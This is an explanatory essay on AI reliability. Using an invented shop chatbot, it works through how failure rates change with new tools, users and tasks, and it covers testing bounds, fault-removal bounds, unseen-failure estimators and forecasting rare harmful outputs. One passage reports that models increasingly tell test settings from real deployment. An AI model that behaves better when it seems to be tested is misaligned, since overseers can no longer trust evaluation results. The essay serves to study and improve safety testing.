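# How AI failures change as systems gain abilities, tools and users

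## What a failure distribution is and what testing assumes about it

The failure distribution of an AI system describes how often the system fails in each of the ways it can fail, under given conditions of use. Developers estimate it by running the system on a sample of situations and counting what goes wrong. They then repair what they can and test again. This method works only if later failures resemble the ones in the sample, which is hard to check in advance because the system, its tools and its users all change after the test.

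Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries, opening hours and returns. Before launch, the staff test it on a few thousand questions from old customer emails and correct the errors they find. It works well once launched. During the following year, the shop connects the chatbot to its payment system so it can issue refunds. Then the shop gives it whole jobs, such as tracing a lost parcel, claiming against the courier and sending a replacement, which take dozens of steps instead of one reply. Meanwhile, one of the shop's clothing lines becomes popular with teenagers, and some of them start writing to the chatbot late at night about subjects unrelated to clothes. The test before launch did not cover issuing refunds, carrying out these longer jobs or talking with teenagers about unrelated subjects.

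The shop is invented, but its history is typical. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* reports that three large Australian chains, Woolworths, Kmart and Bunnings, have begun to roll out chatbots that hold open-ended conversations, and predicts that the next generation will rebook deliveries and place orders.

### Language models, tools and agents

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text, and it writes whole answers by doing this repeatedly. The shop's chatbot combines a language model with the shop's instructions and a text box for the customer. The refund feature adds tool calls, in which the model outputs a structured request with an order number and an amount, and the payment software carries it out. An agent is a language model that pursues a task through such actions, as in the lost parcel example.

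Developers shape the model's behaviour long before a shop uses it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Safety training, which often uses reinforcement learning, is the part of training that aims to make the model refuse dangerous requests and respond with care to people at risk. In red teaming, people or other programs deliberately try to make the system fail before customers or attackers do.

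The whole system matters for testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that an agent's safety depends on its prompts, tools and environment as well as on the underlying model, and that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots. So the shop changed the system when it added refunds, even if the model stayed the same.

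### What counts as a failure

In ordinary software, a failure is a departure from the specification. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) that language models have no specification, so a failure rate holds only for a stated definition of failure and a way of scoring it. The shop has to write its own definition of failure. If it counts only false statements about prices and rules, a polite reply that gives no help to a teenager in danger counts as a success.

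A failure mode is a kind of failure, as opposed to a single occurrence. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts two occurrences that look similar. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer 812.02 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, an AI coding software company, told a developer about a policy that did not exist, which limited each subscription to one device.

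Whether the Air Canada and Cursor cases are one failure mode or two depends on how wide the categories are. Someone who files both under "invents a company policy" will call Cursor's failure a repeat, and might add that anyone who had read about Air Canada could have predicted it. Under narrower categories, such as "invents a refund rule" and "invents a device limit", Cursor's failure is new. Anyone who claims that future failures will be "of the same kind" as past ones therefore has to say how wide the kinds are, because the claim is always true if they are wide enough.

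A failure distribution gives the frequency of each failure mode for a given system and its conditions of use. Corso, Kochenderfer and Lee (2020) set out to estimate such a distribution for a self-driving car in a randomly varying environment. They objected that an older method, which looked for the most likely failure, did not necessarily explore the range of possible failures.

The conditions in which a system is used are called its operational profile, meaning the situations that arise in use and how often each one does. The term comes from John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), Musa proposed that developers divide their effort among a program's functions according to how much people use them. The support of a profile is the set of situations that have any chance of occurring under it. For example, before the shop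 connected its payment system, a conversation in which the chatbot moves money was outside the support.

A fix is any change made in response to an observed failure. It can be retraining, an output filter, a monitor that alerts staff, or a narrower permission such as a cap on refunds.

### The failure rate as a sum

Divide the use of a system into situations. Let p be a situation's share of use and f the rate at which the system fails in it. The overall failure rate is then

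overall failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a sum of this form for single language models, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses it for systems in which several models work together. The cases within each situation should be about equally difficult. Otherwise the situation's f is an average over an untracked mix of easier and harder cases.

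Suppose that at launch 99% of the shop's conversations are ordinary questions, and the chatbot fails in 0.1% of them. The other 1% are with users in distress, and it fails in 5% of those. A year later, after the teenagers arrive, 20% of conversations are with users in distress.

| Situation | Failure rate | Share at launch | Failures per 100,000 conversations | Share a year later | Failures per 100,000 conversations |
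|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0.1% | 99% | 99 | 80% | 80 |
| Users in distress | 5% | 1% | 50 | 20% | 1,000 |
| All | | 100% | 149 | 100% | 1,080 |

The overall failure rate rises sevenfold, from about 0.15% to 1.08%, with no change in the model. The failure distribution also changes, with the share of failures involving someone in distress rising from a third at launch to 93% a year later.

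With two situations, the jump in the overall failure rate equals the change in share times the gap between the two failure rates, which here is 0.19 × 4.9, or 0.93 percentage points. A change of mix affects the overall rate only when the situations' failure rates differ, so the teenagers would make no difference if the chatbot failed equally often with everyone.

Measurements by Tunctürk and colleagues show both cases. Their system reads pages of the European Chemicals Agency and returns the official hazard statements for a substance. They tested three models on nine substances, ten times each, and separated the results for substances with one hazard statement from those with several. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no errors in 20 runs on the single-statement substances and 30 errors in 70 runs on the others. If substances with several statements make up 80% of use, as the researchers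 assumed, its overall failure rate is about 34%. If they make up 20%, it is about 9%. GPT-5-mini made no errors on either group, so the mix did not affect its failure rate, as far as 90 runs can show. Neither model is near the current frontier, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.

Even a low failure rate per conversation can make a failure likely over many conversations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without any failure. For the shop, the chance of 100 conversations in a row without a failure is 86% at launch and 34% a year later. This calculation treats conversations as independent, which is reasonable when each starts with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers exclude systems with memory and tools from their model because they can break this assumption. When the chatbot takes forty steps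 to trace a parcel, for example, a wrong address at step three carries over into later steps.

The sum also gives every failure the same weight, so a wrong closing time counts as much as a refund to a thief. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system can be both reliable and unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues, from a legal perspective, that a low enough error rate does not settle whether to deploy a chatbot, because the consequences depend on what the organisation has made it available to say, receive, promise and do. Multiplying each term by the harm a failure would do in that situation fixes the formula, but that harm must also be estimated, and it changes as soon as the system gets a refund tool.

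### How a good test result can mislead

Suppose the shop's test before launch found no failures. The test may have been too small. In 1,000 test conversations with the same mix as at launch, about ten involve a user in distress. At the true failure rate of one in twenty for that situation, the expected number of failures among those ten is one half, and the chance of seeing none is about 61%. Testing in proportion to use is a sound way to estimate the overall failure rate, but it barely tests the rare situations.

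Red teaming targets the rare situations directly, but it doesn't measure how often failures occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers software-controlled machines, distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. If a red team finds forty bad replies to distressed users, we know that f is above zero, but not whether it is 5% or 0.05%.

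The effective sample size can also be smaller than the number of runs. Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable runs but only nine substances, and they put their effective sample size between 9 and 267. When they counted by substance instead of by run, they could no longer tell whether a majority vote of the three models did worse than the best model alone. A team that tests a thousand rewordings of twenty questions has the same problem. Testing more conversations, and more varied ones, solves it, and statistical bounds indicate how many are needed.

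A test can be large and still have the wrong mix. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) lists among the premises of standard reliability assessment that the test set statistically represents the operational profile. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for language models, seldom come with any evidence for this. If the shop knows f for each situation, it can correct a wrong mix without further testing by putting the new shares into the sum, which gives 1.08%. Knowing the shares is harder. When Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of single-statement substances lie anywhere from 5% to 35% instead of fixing it at 20%, the range of failure rates compatible with their evidence on the voting system widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty still came from having tested the models too little, but they chose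 that interval only as an illustration, and the shop's shift from 1% to 20% is proportionally much larger.

Some situations did not exist when the staff wrote the test. If conversations in which the chatbot can issue a refund grow to 10% of use, and the rest of the traffic looks as it did at launch, the old tests supply 0.13 percentage points of the new overall failure rate. The refund conversations add 10% times their own failure rate, which is unknown, so the total lies between 0.13% and 10.13%. A bigger sample of the old questions or new weights would not narrow that range, because the tests never measured the failure rate in refund conversations. The shop can argue by analogy that a chatbot that rarely misquotes the refund rules will rarely misapply them. The analogy may be a good one, but the test result does not establish it.

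A test can be a situation that rarely occurs in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish between test settings and real deployment, and that this is one reason reliable testing before release has become harder. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the f measured in testing differs from the f that customers get.

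It is not always clear which of these problems a given change causes. A few teenagers probably wrote to the shop in its first month too, so their arrival is a change of mix. The old data is less likely to contain a teenager writing at two in the morning, halfway through a refund, to a chatbot that has been working on her case since the afternoon.

### Fixing and forecasting

A fix that holds in a situation remains useful however common that situation becomes. For example, if the shop retrains its chatbot and cuts the failure rate with distressed users from 5% to 0.5%, the formula gives an overall rate of 0.18% instead of 1.08%, even with the teenagers there.

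*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists removing faults and forecasting faults as separate means to a dependable system. Anyone who cites a long record of repaired failures as a reason for confidence is using past removal as evidence for a forecast. That may be justified, since training that improves a chatbot's replies to distressed adults may also improve its replies to distressed teenagers, and may even make it more careful with money. But the training may have no effect outside the conversations that prompted it, in which case every new tool, longer task and new group of users adds situations whose failure rate nobody has measured.

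The formula doesn't settle whether we can learn anything about future failures from the ones developers have already found and fixed, or, if we can, how far ahead and under what conditions. The answer depends on what happened to the failure rates of real systems when their tools, tasks and users changed.

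## How far testing and fixing get when nothing changes

Suppose the shop keeps the model, its instructions and its tools as they were at launch, the same kinds of customers write in the same proportions, and the staff only test the chatbot and fix the faults they find. No real shop works like this, but these conditions give testing and fixing the best chance of working. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, recommends checking safety claims against this ideal of "invariance of everything", because this exposes claims that rest on far too little evidence.

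### What a clean test establishes

The staff draw 10,000 customer messages at random from the operational profile, and the chatbot answers all of them correctly. If it fails on each message with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance satisfies

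(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the shop, that bound is 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of test runs of this size would have had at least one failure. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 0.03%. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 300,000 failures.

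Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, turn the same evidence into a forecast. They derive that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the system, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without one. After 10,000 messages without a failure, the shop has a 91% chance that the next 1,000 go well, a 50% chance for the next 10,000, and a one in 100,000 chance for the next billion. So a clean test is decent evidence only about a stretch of use no longer than the test.

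Testing takes a long time when failures are rare and each test is slow, as with self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate) to demonstrate a rate that low with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If the cars did kill people at about the human rate, and the testers wanted to estimate that rate to within 20%, they would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. More common outcomes take less driving to test. Drivers report 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate a rate that low.

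Chatbots are easier to test because a program can send them messages all night. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that testers could demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in tests. They add that someone must check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. To lower its upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the shop needs three million messages without a failure, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would work for 50,000 hours.

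### Targets that testing cannot reach

Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, where the usual target for life-critical software was a failure probability of about one in a billion per flight. Such strict targets are reasonable because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini. But if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, testing a single copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

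One proposed way around this was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of this to some inputs being hard for every version. Similarly, a second language model that checks the shop's chatbot may miss errors because the messages that are hard for the chatbot are also hard for it.

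A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next system. If a method has produced a reliable enough system in all n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer with no prior opinion. After ten successes in ten attempts, the eleventh system still has about an 8% chance of falling short, and this figure applies only if the eleventh resembles the other ten.

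Starting with no opinion about a system's safety is a harsh assumption. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody would build a self-driving car without precautions that justify some confidence before the first mile. The writer and his colleagues reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem on that basis. Strong claims remained hard to prove, and confidence after safe driving still depended heavily on confidence beforehand. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to claim a median of a million hours to the next failure, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the claim before testing begins.

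These arguments apply to extreme reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini think accurate predictions are often possible for modest targets, and Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can't, the alternative is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to show the software is extremely reliable. Under British nuclear industry guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, engineers can never assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so other safety mechanisms must provide any further reduction in risk. Similarly, a cap on refunds means the shop doesn't have to show that its system is extremely reliable.

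### What fixing adds

The rule of three describes the chatbot as it stands. Fixing faults improves it, at a rate that depends on how often each fault causes errors. In 1984, Edward Adams studied this in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults show up because thousands of machines run the same software. Removing one hardly helps any single customer, and Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of frequent faults, which turn up early.

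In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) calculated how unreliable a system can still be after a given amount of use if its developers remove every fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault here is a defect that certain inputs trigger, and its rate λ is the probability that a single use triggers it. In a chatbot, a fault is roughly a failure mode defined narrowly enough for one repair to remove it.

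A fault with rate λ stays hidden through t uses with a probability of about e^(−λt), where e is 2.718. It can cause later failures only if it is still there, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t uses is

λ × e^(−λt)

If λ is large, this is tiny because the fault has almost certainly shown itself already. If λ is small, it is tiny because the fault hardly ever does anything. The worst case lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λt) × e^(−λt), which is zero at λ = 1/t, and there the contribution equals 1/(e·t). No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate, so for N faults

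failure rate after t uses ≤ N/(e·t)

With 100 faults and a million uses, the bound is 100/2,718,000, or about 37 failures per million uses. The table shows where such failures come from.

| Rate of the fault | Chance that it is still there after a million uses | Expected failures from it per billion later uses, without repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
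| 1 in a million | 37% | 368 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 90 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 |

The system reaches the bound only if all hundred faults have a rate of exactly one in a million. The rates of real faults vary more. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too pessimistic.

This is a much better prospect than the rule of three offers. It requires only an estimate of N, not a clean test. If the staff keep making repairs after the millionth message, 100 faults can cause at most 100 further failures, however many billions of messages the chatbot answers, because each fault is repaired after it causes one failure. Anyone who expects repeated fixing to produce a safe system is relying on something like this argument.

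Bishop and Bloomfield checked the bound against failure records. In an experiment with 31 known faults and a stable stream of random inputs, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty repair. Field data were less consistent. A telephone exchange called Tropico-R sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, then got worse after long use, apparently because customers were installing it at new sites with other configurations. For the field systems, Bishop and Bloomfield had to guess N, and they set it at about one and a half times the number of faults already found. The comparison is therefore a fair check on the shape of the curve, but it is weak evidence that the bound can forecast failures.

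In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) use methods from thermodynamics to reach nearly the same bound. They prove that the failure rate after t tests is at most k/t, where k is smaller than the initial number of bugs, and argue that in a large system the rate stays close to k/t over a wide range of t. Any single bug's chance of surviving falls exponentially, but once testers have removed the bugs that appear once in a thousand tests, those that appear once in ten thousand cause most failures, and so on. Each tenfold increase in testing cuts the failure rate to a tenth and removes the same number of bugs, about 2.3k. With k = 10, going from one million tests to ten million removes about 23 bugs and lowers the rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

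This pattern requires faults whose rates span many orders of magnitude. Brady and colleagues find such a range in Adams's data, although the frequent faults follow a somewhat different curve from the rare ones. A program with only a few bugs improves much faster.

Some systems improve more slowly than k/t, at least for a while. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. At the 40th failure, it had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated time to the next failure was 289. At the 130th, it had run for 74,364, and the estimate was 1,054. The total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. The total running time was now about 70 times that estimate. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's premises, this ratio cannot exceed N/e, so the program must have started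 with at least about 190 faults, of which about 60 remained.

### What the results assume

The rule of three holds only if tests are drawn independently from a fixed profile and someone notices every failure. The results about fixing also require that every repair fully removes the fault, that no new faults appear, and that the number of old faults is limited.

Counting n draws overstates the evidence when they aren't independent. If the shop's 10,000 messages are only rewordings of 20 questions, the upper bound can be as high as 14% instead of 0.03%. Repetition also weakens the evidence from fixing. In the 31-fault experiment, the testers started again from the first input after each repair, and Bishop and Bloomfield left those repeats out when they measured t.

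If the profile changes, t no longer measures how much testing each fault has had. Suppose 20 of the chatbot's 100 faults can cause failures only in refund conversations. After a million messages without refunds, all 20 are still there. For a system with several modes of use, Bishop and Bloomfield predict a saw-tooth pattern, in which the failure rate jumps whenever a new mode begins and the original bound applies again once use has covered all the modes. This fits a shop whose Christmas rush comes every year, but a shop that adds a tool every few months keeps introducing new modes, and the failure rate jumps each time. Brady and colleagues similarly report from their own work as developers that testers soon find few bugs in a program, but a different tester who takes it over quickly finds important ones.

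If the staff or the grading model catches only one failure in ten, both bounds become ten times higher. The upper bound from a clean test of 10,000 messages rises to 0.3%, and the Bishop-Bloomfield bound rises from 37 to 368 failures per million. Slow diagnosis also raises the Bishop-Bloomfield bound, to N·d/(e·t) if each fault has to cause d failures before developers find and remove it.

The biggest difference between language models and the programs these researchers had in mind is how they are repaired. Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one fault leaves the rates of the others unchanged, which is plausible when a programmer corrects one line. Retraining adjusts the numbers that produce all of a model's answers, so it can remove faults nobody has seen, or make them worse.

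A repair can also create a new fault. If the staff introduce one at message 999,000, it has had only a thousand messages in which to cause a failure when the count reaches a million. It could then contribute up to 1/(e × 1,000), or 368 failures per million messages, ten times the bound for the hundred original faults together. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that this effect fades with continued use, as does the effect of faults introduced by an upgrade. That assumes the additions stop; a steady supply of new faults needs a separate calculation. Littlewood and Strigini are more concerned, because the harm from a single bad fix has no upper limit. They cite Adams's evidence that in some large systems, a fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

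Even the premise that looks most harmless, that the number of faults N is limited and can be estimated, is doubtful for a language model. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in ordinary software from, for example, its length in lines of code. A language model has no equivalent measure, and estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen is a separate statistical problem. Suppose the chatbot has ten million faults, such as odd combinations of product, phrasing and context that produce a wrong answer, and each occurs on average once in a billion messages. Its failure rate is 1%. After a million messages, the staff have seen and perfectly repaired about 10,000 faults, but the failure rate has fallen only to 0.999%.

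## Failures nobody has seen yet

A log of past failures holds some evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. Many new failure modes are probably still to come if almost all those in the log have occurred only once, and few if most have recurred. Statisticians have developed estimates based on this idea, and a more recent method forecasts rare failures from near misses. The usefulness of either approach depends on why nobody has seen the failure.

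### Why a failure can be missing from the tests

A rare known failure is one the staff have already identified but that seldom happens. If the shop's chatbot misquotes the return period for sale items once in 50,000 messages, a test of 10,000 messages has an 82% chance of missing the error. A known gap is a situation the staff know they haven't tested, such as refund conversations in the week the payment system goes live. They know to check those conversations, though they can't predict what will go wrong in them.

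In risk analysis, an unknown unknown is a failure mode that nobody has listed and so nobody tests for. Suppose the chatbot confirms the delivery address to anyone who quotes an order number, and a man uses this to find his former wife. If nobody at the shop had thought of this risk, a reviewer who saw such a conversation during testing might have marked it as good service.

Machine-learning researchers often use "unknown unknown" to mean an error that a model makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an image classifier whose training pictures show only black dogs and white or brown cats. It learns to go by colour and confidently labels a white dog as a cat. "Confident error" is a clearer name for this, because a developer could easily have predicted the trouble with white dogs, and a model may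 have low confidence when it makes an error that nobody predicted.

A model's confident errors are hard to find because reviewers usually check the cases where it is unsure. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), calculated that if 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and a classifier gets 95% of pages right, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. They instead paid people up to 50 cents for each page they found that the classifier had misclassified, with higher payments for more confident errors. The classifier was wrong about 27% of the pages submitted for hate speech, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over confidence levels. It had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors people found. Like red teaming, this method finds errors but doesn't measure how common they are.

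Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search with a program that groups similar inputs on which the model is confident. A person checks a few inputs from each group, and the program assigns more of a fixed number of checks to the groups where errors turn up. This works only if confident errors cluster and the recorded features can tell the clusters apart. The program also searches only inputs that someone has already collected, so it can't find errors on white dogs unless the collection includes some.

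### Closed and open worlds

A test with a fixed list of failure modes relies on the closed-world assumption that everything that can go wrong is on the list. An open-world assumption allows for failures that aren't. For example, a classifier that knows only cats and dogs will label a horse as one or the other because it has no other answer. In open-set recognition, which Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalised in 2013, the classifier can also answer that an image belongs to none of its known classes. This may not help with the white dog, which belongs to a known class and only looks unfamiliar.

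The shop faces the same choice when it files incidents. If the form has twelve fixed categories, staff have to file the case of the man looking for his former wife under "other", and the log can never show a new kind of failure. To estimate what is still unseen, the staff need a log in which reviewers add a category whenever an incident fits no existing one.

### Counting the kinds that have occurred once

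Suppose reviewers have classified 10,000 incidents, and 30 failure modes appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is

kinds seen once / incidents = 30/10,000 = 0.3%

The method estimates what statisticians call the missing mass. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking German naval ciphers in the Second World War.

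To see why it works, we can set aside one of the 10,000 incidents at random and check whether its kind occurs among the other 9,999. There is a 0.3% chance that it doesn't, because only 30 incidents are of a kind that appears once. If all incidents come independently from the same distribution, the next incident is like the one set aside, except that it is compared with 10,000 incidents instead of 9,999, so its chance of being a new kind is almost the same. The argument doesn't depend on how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

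The 0.3% is a share of incidents, not of conversations. At the shop's launch rate of 149 failures per 100,000 conversations, a new kind of failure would occur about once in 220,000 conversations. The figure also depends on how reviewers define the categories, because dividing "invents a policy" into many narrower kinds produces more kinds that appear once. The method also requires staff to leave faults in place while they count. If they repair each fault perfectly after its first failure, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's calculation, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%. That is correct, since any further failure must be of a new kind, but it doesn't help staff judge how often such failures will occur.

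A related formula, Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many kinds remain unseen. It also uses the number of kinds seen twice. For a large log,

unseen kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

If 30 failure modes appear once and ten appear twice, the lower bound on the number of unseen modes is 30²/(2 × 10), or 45. Let μ be the average number of times a mode would appear in a log of this size. The chances that it appears never, once and twice are about e^(−μ), μe^(−μ) and μ²e^(−μ)/2. Summing each expression over all modes gives f₀, f₁ and f₂, the expected numbers of modes seen never, once and twice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂ for any values of μ, and dividing by 2f₂ gives the bound. The two sides are equal only if all modes are equally common.

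At least 45 kinds of failure share 0.3% of incidents, so each kind accounts for an average of at most one in 15,000 incidents. There is no upper bound on the number of kinds, since a million could share the same 0.3% if each were rare enough.

These counts can show that repeated fixing will achieve little. One example is the chatbot with ten million faults, each with a rate of one in a billion. If the staff logged failures for a million messages without repairing anything, they would see about 9,990 faults once and five faults twice. The Good-Turing estimate, now per message, is 9,990/1,000,000, nearly the whole failure rate of 1%, so almost all future failures will be of kinds not yet in the log. Chao1 gives about ten million unseen faults, but with only five repeats, that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

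### Residual risk in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies both estimates to fuzzing, which tests a program by automatically feeding it huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Böhme borrowed the statistics from ecologists, who use them to estimate how many species a survey has missed. He treats each path that an input takes through the code as a species, including paths that end in a crash.

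His main example is libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library that never crashed during a week of fuzzing. After 24 hours, 95 paths had occurred exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was about eight in ten million. A first crash would also count as a new species, so this estimate is also an upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input exposes a crash when none has occurred so far. For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of about 0.24 in ten million. The Good-Turing estimate covers everything on unseen paths, including wrong output without a crash.

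The estimated total number of paths, which follows from Böhme's counts and the Chao1 formula, was less steady.

| Running time | Inputs | Paths found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 |

The 12-hour estimate was about 18% higher than the final one, and the fuzzer later found more paths than the total estimated at 24 hours. A likely reason is that this fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so its sampling distribution keeps changing. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias, meaning that the chance of hitting a particular error rises as the campaign goes on. A red team that learns from its successes would distort a failure log in the same way.

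The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high when one test reveals several new things. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an invented program in which the hundredth input enters a rarely visited region and touches about a thousand new pieces of code. Dividing the number of pieces seen once by the number of inputs then gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one such piece, and get 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their estimate was a fifth of Good-Turing's. If one bad parcel claim contained a dozen new failures, the shop would likewise need to count jobs instead of failures.

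However it is corrected, the estimate covers only the inputs the fuzzer can generate. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues note in *Reachable Coverage* (2023) that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach.

### Forecasting from near misses

Good-Turing needs a log of distinct outcomes to count, but the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) works even if every test passed. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Of two queries that the model refused, one might have an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other one in a billion, which makes the first much more likely to produce a failure if it is repeated.

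Suppose testers have 900 queries and want to know how dangerous the worst of 90,000 will be. They compute each query's elicitation probability p and convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and puts probabilities many orders of magnitude apart on a manageable scale. Then they keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, implies that for many distributions the top of a sample follows a simple pattern:

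log(fraction of queries scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

The testers fit this straight line to the ten points and extend it until the fraction is 1/90,000. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in rarity raises the score by 0.5.

| Rarity of the query | Score | Chance of a harmful answer per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 90 (tested) | −2.5 | 1 in 195,000 |
| 1 in 900 (tested) | −2.0 | 1 in 1,600 |
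| 1 in 9,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1 in 88 |
| 1 in 90,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 1 in 15 |

Testers who tried each of the 900 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but the forecast is that the worst of 90,000 queries would produce one in every 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, starting at 100 queries, 72% came that close and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

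Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. The misuse experiments met both conditions by design, because one model wrote the queries for each substance from a single prompt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model and that people may use it in new settings. Testers also have to name a behaviour before they can compute its probability, so the method forecasts only rare failures of kinds they already know about.

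### Follow-up work in 2026

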